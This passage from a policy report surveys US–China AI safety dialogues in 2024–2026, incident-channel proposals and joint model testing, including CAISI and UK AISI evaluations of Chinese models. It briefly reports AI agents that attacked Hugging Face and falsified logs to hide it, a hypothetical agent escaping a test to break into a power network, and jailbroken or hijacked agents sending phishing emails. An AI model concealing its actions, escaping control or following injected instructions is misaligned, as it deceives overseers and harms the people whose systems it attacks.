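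CnAISDA held a closed-door workshop on evaluation, standards and cooperation on 18 July 2026, during the World AI Conference in Shanghai. More than 70 people attended, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India. Science and technology officials from foreign embassies also attended, which makes the event closer to Track 1.5 than Track 2.

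Yao opened the workshop by presenting his Tsinghua team's work on automated evaluation of frontier models. He named three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". He also argued that evaluations build trust only if others can reproduce them. Xue spoke about assessing countries' AI capabilities, and Xu Wei, also of Tsinghua, spoke about safety benchmarks. Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a model for grading safety capabilities. The participants also discussed whether countries could recognise each other's standards and what AI safety institutes should do.

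These are the right subjects for comparing Chinese and foreign test results. But the Institute for AI International Governance, one of the hosts, reported no joint text, shared test or plan for a next step. Holding the meeting may have been a large part of its purpose. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that Beijing backs CnAISDA mainly because it wants a part in global discussions, and a well-attended workshop serves that aim even without an agreement.

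### Do the proposals reach officials?

Some of the scientists have access to senior officials. On 24 July 2025 Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, met the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and other experts, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025). Chen belongs to the Politburo, the party's top two dozen officials. Concordia AI reports that Yao was also there. Hinton then met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, and told him that AI must remain under human control. The official accounts of the two meetings don't mention specific risks or any decision.

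IDAIS makes stronger claims about its own meetings, saying that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the Beijing statement in 2024 and that the scientists presented the Shanghai statement to senior officials a year later. It does not name the officials, and their response may have been politeness rather than support. The clearest documented use of the statements is outside the Chinese government. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, cites the Oxford and Beijing statements in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

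Similar wording is weak evidence of influence. Three months after the London statement, the chair's statement at the 2026 World AI Conference called for cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminals. Xi Jinping said in a speech at the same conference that AI should always be under human control. The London group might have influenced the passage on terrorists, although governments often choose to cooperate on terrorism because few of them object to it. The concern about control is older than the dialogues. In July 2023, three months before the Oxford meeting, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, warned the Security Council that AI could become a "runaway wild horse" and said people must be able to press a stop button. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects this and similar remarks.

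CAICT is a better test because its staff took part and it later published its own views. Wei Kai, who directs its AI institute, and his colleague Hu Naying signed the Shanghai statement, which says that some current AI systems already show a tendency to undermine their creators' control. Four months later, CAICT published its low ranking for loss of control. That ranking was mostly about a future AGI, so it doesn't strictly contradict the statement, but the signatures clearly didn't make the subject a priority. The dialogue may have contributed to CAICT's later decision to add loss of control to its safety benchmark, but so may the published experiments on the subject.

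Chinese leaders also hear about AI risks from people outside these groups. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University who did not sign any of the first four IDAIS statements, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. That July he warned publicly that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond human control, but there is no public record of whether he gave the Politburo the same warning.

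### Is it just a small circle agreeing with itself?

The membership lists partly support this criticism. Of the 32 people who signed the Shanghai statement, 21 had signed at least one earlier statement, and several of those 21 work for the organisers. At least eight of the 14 members of the 2026 Singapore steering committee have also signed IDAIS statements. People who accept invitations to a dialogue on extreme risks usually take those risks seriously already, so their agreement is weak evidence of what other Chinese scientists think, and even weaker evidence of what the ministries think.

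Governments also tend to have different priorities. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that in consultations before one of the official AI meetings in summer 2026, most groups that responded put safety first, but governments put capacity-building first. And the scientists can't carry out their own proposals. Only governments can negotiate and enforce the "legal compact" the London group wants, which would require testing before release.

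Defenders of the dialogues reply that experts can prepare terms and proposals for officials to adopt when they are ready. The best Chinese evidence for this is the risk framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. Its yellow and red lines resemble the thresholds the Venice group proposed, and it covers most of the dangers on the Beijing list. The laboratory also tested models against the framework, which made the diplomatic term "red line" measurable.

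The influence may have run in both directions, though. Zhou Bowen suggested yellow and red lines in July 2024, two months before the Venice meeting. The laboratory also takes part in the dialogues and is not a regulator, so its framework shows that the ideas can be put to use, but not that officials have accepted them. If Zhou persuaded TC260's WG9 to write similar thresholds into a national standard, that would be much stronger evidence.

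Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that the International Dialogues and a growing number of Track 2 talks already cover many of the technical questions about misuse, and that the main obstacles are political. Her centre organises such talks, so she has a reason to rate them highly, and the lack of an agreed test for any red line suggests that more technical work remains than she implies. She is more convincing about what she calls the "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities have most of the knowledge about frontier risks but governments have the power to act on it.

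Xiao's own proposal is that the relevant agencies in both countries name emergency contacts for serious AI incidents. This is close to the subject of the workshop CISS and Carnegie helped to host a year earlier, and it is small enough for the official US–China dialogue to take up without first agreeing on a red line.

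## What have government-to-government talks with China agreed?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed in writing to hold a dialogue on AI risks and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. There was no public evidence that they had used the channel, compared test results or agreed on a risk threshold. Most of the commitments so far have been to hold further talks.

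### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 to begin official talks on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, led the Chinese side. Besides diplomats, his delegation included officials from CAC and the science and industry ministries, who could regulate Chinese companies.

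The two governments published separate accounts of the meeting but no joint text. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's technology sector. The governments did not hold a second round of talks under Biden.

Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with this understanding. That is plausible, but the presidents' staff could have negotiated the understanding separately.

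The Lima understanding covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system could still help to detect a missile launch, select targets or recommend a response, and a leader with only minutes to act might rely heavily on the recommendation. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's CISS considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, according to a summary of his views in AI Safety in China. He wants the two countries to agree on red lines for its use there and to bring in other nuclear powers such as Britain, France and Russia. The understanding also does not apply to commercial models, so it adds little to frontier AI risk assessment beyond showing that the two presidents could agree on a statement about human control.

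### The lapse and the Beijing summit

After Geneva, the two governments didn't formally discuss AI risks for two years. Some Chinese experts pressed for a return to talks. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the Track 1 dialogue. At the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks.

President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry then announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but did not say what it would cover. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety.

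Bessent's aim is narrow enough to negotiate, but awkward for China. Non-state actors can download open-weight models, so applying his aim literally in an agreement would restrict Chinese releases much more than American ones.

Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, set out terms that Beijing might find easier to accept. She proposed exchanging incident reports, model evaluation methods and experience of red-teaming, if both sides did so. She wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk-assessment frameworks that the United States had defined alone, and that AI security should not become an excuse for restricting open-source models. Her views aren't official policy, but they are probably a good guide to what Chinese negotiators would refuse.

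Another essay that week came from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential foreign policy think tank. It cited the International AI Safety Report to argue that AI capabilities were advancing quickly and that the two countries had to manage the risks together. This is a clear case of Chinese foreign policy analysts using the report to support official talks, though it doesn't show that officials had accepted the report's findings.

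Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, a timetable China did not confirm. They took about four months.

### The September talks

Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*, reports that the Americans proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent said he wanted a shared view of common goals and threats, and more transparency between the two leading AI powers. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua said only that the two men discussed issues "relating to AI". The talks did not cover chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. By the next morning, Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal.

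On 24 September China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as the first US–China dialogue on AI, held under the two countries' mechanism for economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). This description leaves out the Geneva talks, which Beijing presumably sees as part of a different series with a previous US administration.

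Beijing chose He Lifeng to lead the talks, which puts them in the hands of the officials who negotiate tariffs. Asia Society had been watching which foreign ministry department Beijing would choose. As a vice premier, he can probably get CAC and the industry ministry to cooperate more easily than the foreign ministry can. But neither he nor Bessent runs a body that tests models, and the dialogue is likely to suffer when trade negotiations go badly, because the two share leaders and a calendar.

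### One dialogue, two names

Trump and Xi met at the White House later that week and approved both the dialogue and the channel. The White House published the American version late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) gives the fact sheet's main terms in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's version.

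The two texts match in substance. Both provide for a dialogue on "risks and benefits", a bilateral communication channel for incidents, and another meeting in or by November. Neither defines an incident or mentions model testing.

The American text calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and describes the channel as one for "SI incidents", while the Chinese text uses "China-US AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use his term.

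Much of this is branding, since Bessent uses "SI" for the whole technology, but the term could cause trouble in a technical agreement. Specialists usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. Someone who read the American text in that sense would conclude that the channel did not cover a present-day agent that breaks into a hospital's computers, though experts expect it to handle just this kind of incident. Negotiators could avoid the problem by listing the covered systems and behaviours instead of relying on either name.

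Chinese ministries also describe the dialogue slightly differently from one another. On 28 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" and said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI. His remarks, as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, do not mention the trade mechanism. The foreign ministry may want a larger part in later rounds, or the two ministries may have been speaking to different audiences.

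### What the incident channel would need

If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company's network, China would see an intrusion from American servers and have to decide whether it was under attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, pointed out that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an event was not deliberate. Xiao Qian had already warned in May that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for an attack.

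For a warning to arrive in time, the company would first have to notice what its agent had done and tell its own government. Paul Triolo argues in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Even with such rules, a company may not know it has anything to report. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

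The government would then need a threshold for warning the other side. Triolo suggested that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would produce more warnings than Chan's, and earlier ones, since an agent usually has to get into a system before it can damage it.

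Each government would also need someone to receive messages. Triolo thought the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach the two leaders. Press comparisons with the Cold War "red telephone" fit Sisson's case better than Triolo's, where engineers would be more useful than leaders. CNCERT would be a reasonable choice to receive messages in China because it already issues technical warnings and works with CAC. CAISI could fill a similar role in the United States, but neither government has named a recipient.

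*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed stricter terms than the official texts contain. It relayed a Chinese negotiator's explanation that time had been very short in September, so the two sides planned to move on to specific issues in November. It proposed that they first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours amount to serious loss of control, and then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one side fails to report. It argued that without notifications there would be no record of cases from which to learn how risks develop. The channel is therefore relevant to assessment as well as emergencies, because real incidents show how models behave outside tests.

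None of these details was public when the two leaders next met. InfoCom, a Greek technology publication, reported in September that the White House had given no starting date for the channel. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found nothing in public statements about who would staff it or what would follow an alert. There is no public example of a message sent through it. The governments might have exchanged contact details privately, but the available evidence shows only that they agreed to the channel, not that it is working.

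### Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices

Bessent came closer to discussing frontier AI risk assessment in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share their "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that he warned the two countries to have no illusions about their differences.

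In an exchange of practices, American officials could explain how long testers get with a model before release, and Chinese officials could explain what CAC's security assessment involves, without either side sharing results that show what a particular model can do. Even this limited exchange would help foreign assessors, because it's hard to tell from outside whether a bad result on a frontier risk test can delay a Chinese model. However, Bessent only said he expected the exchange to happen, and he did not say which institutes would take part.

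In a commentary for the Chinese news organisation Caixin two weeks later, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, Gilad Abiri (2026) argued that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. That would move the talks from comparing practices to discussing obligations, a step neither government has offered to take.

### The Shenzhen summit

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese readout also included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according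 to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of the commitment from the same interview: that humans are involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that no "major military operation" begins without a human. The first would cover a drone's choice of target, while the second might let a general approve an operation and leave thousands of later choices to machines. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*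 also asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike, and reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentioned no specific limits on military systems. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

The Shenzhen understanding covers more than the Lima one but is weaker evidence of a commitment. Xi's general statement about human control is consistent with what Bessent described but doesn't confirm it. China's military also has an incentive to reduce human control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries, and that without clear limits commanders could come to depend on machine recommendations.

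Trump also told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. This was a change of tone from September, when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails. But VOA quotes him rejecting "any form of globalist regulation" of AI at the APEC summit, so it would be unwise to read much into a phrase from a press briefing.

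Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, where the three agreed to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks. Sun had proposed in May that Russia join the Lima understanding, but the leaders did not announce that it had.

### Did the November round take place?

There is no public confirmation that the next dialogue took place. 聯合新聞網, a Taiwanese news site, reported that the two sides had formally confirmed 27 November as the date. Preparations were under way within the trade consultation mechanism, and the teams had discussed the agenda and participants online and in person. On 24 November, Caixin still said the round was planned for that month. By early December, neither government appeared to have published an account of the meeting, a list of participants or a result.

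Officials may have met without publicity, postponed the round, or decided that the Shenzhen summit had done enough, since Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue. If a round did take place, Bessent and He are the most likely to have led it, because they led the September talks and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes them as the officials who created the dialogue. Neither the meeting nor their attendance has been confirmed.

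Trade tensions made the timing poor in any case. On 25 November, two days before the reported date, Washington announced plans for new tariffs on several trading partners, including a 20 per cent tariff on China. China's commerce ministry replied that it reserved the right to take countermeasures. The ministry had just extended its suspension of a ban on mineral exports to the United States, but only until 27 January 2027, and the wider trade truce was due to expire on 10 January. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) covers both moves. There is no evidence that the tariff dispute stopped the AI talks, but the same senior officials had to deal with both.

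Xi was due to meet Trump again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, their fourth meeting of the year. At that meeting, naming a contact for the incident channel or setting a date to exchange testing practices would be better evidence of progress than another statement about human control. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the two governments could agree to, given their relationship.

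### Britain's dialogue with China

Britain has its own official AI dialogue with China. It seems better placed than the American one to discuss testing, because Britain's AISI already evaluates Chinese open-weight models, has met Beijing-AISI, and wrote the testing software that the Shanghai AI Laboratory uses. Britain and China also risk less by revealing a testing method to each other than the United States and China do, because those two are competing to build the most capable models.

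There is no clear public record of the British dialogue producing an agreed text, a shared test or an incident channel. Its main value so far may be to give officials another way to communicate if relations between Washington and Beijing break down. London would still have to pass any Chinese warning about an American company's model on to Washington, because it could not order the company to act.

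### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

China has not signed the most specific text from the international summits after Bletchley, a ministerial statement on AI safety that 27 countries and the European Union adopted in Seoul in May 2024, a week after the Geneva talks. The signatories said they would work on identifying thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Their examples included helping non-state actors to develop chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. China also did not sign the shorter declaration that ten countries and the European Union had adopted the day before.

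One Chinese company, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), joined 15 other developers in making the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. The commitments ask companies to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below them. The Chinese government had not endorsed this approach to thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, and no outside body enforces them.

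The positions reversed at the Paris summit in February 2025, when China signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI and the United States and Britain did not. Britain said the statement was not clear enough about global governance and did not adequately address national security. The statement concentrates on access, sustainability and work, so an assessor can infer little from China's signature about its view of dangerous capabilities.

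The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026. It calls for trustworthy AI and voluntary cooperation, and covers economic growth and access to AI as well as safety. Getting both governments to accept the same text again after Paris had some diplomatic value. But the declaration contains no shared threshold or duty to test models, which is probably part of why both could accept it.

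### The UN Global Dialogue and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China prefers to work through the United Nations, where every government has a seat. The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, together with the scientific panel on which Wang Jian and Song Haitao sit. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Governments, companies and civil society groups use it to discuss civilian AI, but it doesn't test models or make binding rules.

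The Global Dialogue could still affect risk assessment if governments used it to respond to the scientific panel's findings. A Chinese delegate who publicly accepted the panel's warning about unreliable control of AI agents would be speaking for Beijing, which Wang and Song can't do. But with so many countries present, the discussion also has to cover access to computing power, skills and investment, which matter more to many governments than tests of the few most capable models.

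Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at the World AI Conference in July 2025, with Shanghai as the intended headquarters. It was founded in July 2026. Under the original proposal, it would promote cooperation on innovation, help developing countries build their AI capacity, and coordinate rules and technical standards while respecting differences between countries.

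Under this mandate, the organisation could most plausibly contribute to frontier AI risk assessment by setting standards. If it adopted a common format for reporting tests, for example, a foreign institute could more easily check a result from CAICT. There is no public evidence that the organisation has tested a frontier model or set a risk threshold. A testing standard would have limited effect unless the organisation's members included the countries that host the leading developers and testing institutes.

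### Announced, written down and put into operation

| Subject | What officials announced | What a public text contains | What is known to be in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | An official US–China exchange on AI risks | Separate accounts, no joint text | One meeting, then a two-year lapse |
| Lima understanding, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | A short statement of principle | No known means of verification |
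| US–China AI dialogue, 2026 | Talks on risks and benefits | Matching American and Chinese texts under different names | A September meeting; the November round is unconfirmed |
| Incident channel | Prompt warnings about serious AI incidents | An agreement to create it, without a definition of an incident | No known staff, starting date or message |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent's expectation for the dialogue | Nothing in the September texts | No known exchange |
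| Shenzhen military understanding | Human involvement in military decisions, according to Bessent | Only Xi's general statement that AI should stay under human control | No known rules or monitoring |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's announcement of 20 November | No known text | Nothing known |
| UK–China AI dialogue | Official talks on AI | No clear public record of an agreed text | No known joint test |
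| Seoul summit, 2024 | Work towards shared risk thresholds | A ministerial statement that China did not sign | One Chinese company's voluntary commitments |
| Paris and New Delhi summits | Broad international cooperation on AI | Two declarations that China supported | No testing duty or threshold |
| UN Global Dialogue | A forum for all governments | A General Assembly resolution | First meeting in July 2026; no testing role |
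| World AI Cooperation Organization | Cooperation on development, capacity and standards | China's proposal of 2025 | Founded in July 2026; no known risk assessments |

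## How could Chinese and foreign institutes test models together, and what could they safely share?

Chinese and foreign institutes could start by running the same agreed test on a model both can download, then comparing results task by task. There is no public record of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or Britain's AISI doing this with a Chinese partner. An international network that does not include China has held three joint testing exercises, and its members found it hard to get comparable results even among friendly governments.

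### The network of institutes and its joint tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in November 2024. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with the United Kingdom as coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

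The network held its exercises in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The third and largest tested AI agents, and the network published the results at a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists every member except the United States as a participant.

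Singapore led the half of the third exercise that tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. The participants used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Agents behaved safely in about 40 per cent of the English tasks. One model's best result in any language was about 57 per cent, and the other's was about 35 per cent. The best results in the earlier exercise on conversation reached about 99 per cent, although the models and topics were different.

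The participants also tested two other models as judges of the agents' behaviour. Their verdicts differed from those of human reviewers in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases, and were more lenient in most languages. An institute that relies on a judge model could therefore rate the same agent as safer than an institute that uses human reviewers would.

AISI led the other half, which tested cyber skills. Testers from Britain, Australia and the EU ran two open-source models on two public sets of hacking problems, Cybench and Intercode, first with identical settings and then with varied ones. One model got worse as the testers raised the temperature, a setting that makes answers more random, while the other hardly changed. Doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process produced almost no extra successes. Swapping a single tool or prompt didn't matter much either, but the agents ran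 into faults in the test machines on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed.

The participants were mainly studying methods, and they cautioned that they tested few models and had limited statistical power. The exercise is therefore useful for learning what two institutes have to align when they test together, though it is only weak evidence about how dangerous agents are.

The network completed its first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The document is public, so Chinese institutes can read it. It covers automated tests of what a model can do, but not tests of safeguards or studies of how much a model helps a human attacker. Both are central to frontier AI risk assessment, so the guidance is only a partial basis for comparing Chinese and foreign results.

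As far as public accounts show, China has contributed neither testers nor model test results to the three exercises. The third covered nine languages, including Mandarin, with which a Chinese institute could obviously have helped. It is unclear whether Beijing has ever asked to join. It still prefers the United Nations as the main venue, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). However, the United Nations has no testing institute.

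### What foreign institutes found in Chinese models

CAISI published its first large evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

DeepSeek did worse on safeguards. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique (wording requests to get past a model's safeguards), its most secure model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on that model were also 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

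CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". A Chinese institute could hardly endorse a report framed that way, but it could check the jailbreak figure without accepting the rest.

CAISI later found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. In May 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4, and the result depended heavily on who chose the tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was level with American models about two months old, while CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

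CAISI used some benchmarks that it has not published. This may explain part of the gap, because developers can train a model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, and inflate its score on those tests. But DeepSeek or a Chinese institute cannot check CAISI's work without access to the private questions. Running some private tests jointly would help settle such a disagreement.

AISI and CAISI jointly tested the next major Chinese release, Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The two institutes released their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) and updated them in August. They used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and The Last Ones, a simulated company network.

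| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: tasks in which the model could run any code it liked on the target | 0 of 41 | Not stated | 20 of 41 on average |
| ExploitBench: overall score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Simulated network: average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the entire network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it access. But the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

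K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities, but the public versions keep them on. For an ordinary attacker, the practical gap between K3 and the American models is therefore smaller than the gap in their scores.

### How China responded

It is unclear whether a Chinese ministry or testing body has formally responded to these findings or tried to reproduce them. CAICT's tests of coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai also found weak safeguards, which supports CAISI's general conclusion about jailbreaks, though not its exact figure.

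Chinese authorities have also been developing more tests of their own. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports on a state-led benchmark that covers data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). These subjects overlap little with the exploit tests that AISI and CAISI ran ten days later.

China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger the country's critical infrastructure, according to The Standard. The Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access in China, which makes it hard for Chinese testers to check his claim. Foreign institutes can download most leading Chinese models, but Chinese institutes can't do the same with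 the best American ones.

### What outside tests miss

Assessors can learn only part of what they need to know from a model, even when they can download it. Foreign institutes can't test a Chinese model while its developer is still training it, when a warning could do the most good. They were able to test K3 earlier than usual because Moonshot offered it as an online service first, so they could publish results four days before the planned release of the weights. But they could not require Moonshot to delay the release, and they ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

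The developer's records are harder to replace. Moonshot knows what data it trained K3 on, which dangerous abilities its staff noticed during training, and how often customers try to misuse the service. It may also monitor accounts in ways that a tester with a downloaded copy would not see.

Filling these gaps would require cooperation from the company or from a Chinese body with power over it. CAC could in principle ask for such records, though there is no public sign that it would pass them to a foreign institute.

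### Four forms of cooperation

The easiest form of cooperation is an exchange of methods, in which each institute explains how it chooses tasks, prompts a model and scores the answers, without handing over models or results. This fits the argument in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) that the United States has a security interest in AI safety without needing to trust China or share frontier models with it. Some of the exchange can happen without a meeting, since the Shanghai AI Laboratory already uses AISI's Inspect software. However, institutes that describe the same procedure can still carry it out differently.

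Parallel testing would expose such differences, and with an open-weight model neither institute would need access to the other's systems. But the model would usually be Chinese, and Beijing might object to a programme that examined only Chinese products. Including an American open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, would help address that objection, even if testing it revealed little about frontier models.

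Mutual recognition would go further, with each country accepting the other's results without repeating the tests. This would save a lot of work when developers release new models every few weeks. At the first meeting of WG9, TC260's AI safety group, Zhou Bowen proposed exploring the idea. Each country would need to trust that the other's institute is competent and would report results even if they embarrassed its own country's companies. The Shanghai AI Laboratory develops models itself, and CAISI has an official role in advancing American leadership in AI, so each side would have reason to doubt the other.

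The two institutes could begin by accepting each other's results on a few specified tests where they had repeatedly got similar results. Each could keep the right to rerun a random sample of those tests. Accepting a result would not commit either government to the other's decision about whether to allow the model.

The fourth option is for a third country to host the test. Singapore is a plausible host because it belongs to NAAIMES and has worked with BAAI, the Beijing research institute, on red-teaming. Chinese and American institutes could each give Singapore a set of tasks. Singapore would run both sets on the same model and return the scores, without showing either side the other's tasks.

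This would work best for an open-weight model. With a closed model, the developer could keep the weights on its own servers, but it might then be able to record every secret question. It could instead send the weights to the host, but they might be stolen. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that testers need privacy as much as model owners do, and that current methods protect testers particularly poorly. The host would also have to protect its staff and computers from two very capable intelligence services.

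### Which research is safest to share with a rival?

In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) examined four areas of research: ways to verify claims about AI, written protocols, shared infrastructure such as software and computing power, and evaluations. For each, they considered whether cooperation might improve dangerous AI abilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, reveal other national secrets, or give someone a chance to commit sabotage. The table summarizes their reasoning.

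| Area | Better AI everywhere | Advantage to the rival | Exposed secrets | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Unlikely in most cases | Avoidable if the claims concern facts both sides already know | Possible, for example during a data centre visit | Hidden backdoors |
| Protocols | Very unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable by choosing the subject | No direct route, but states may bend standards in their favour |
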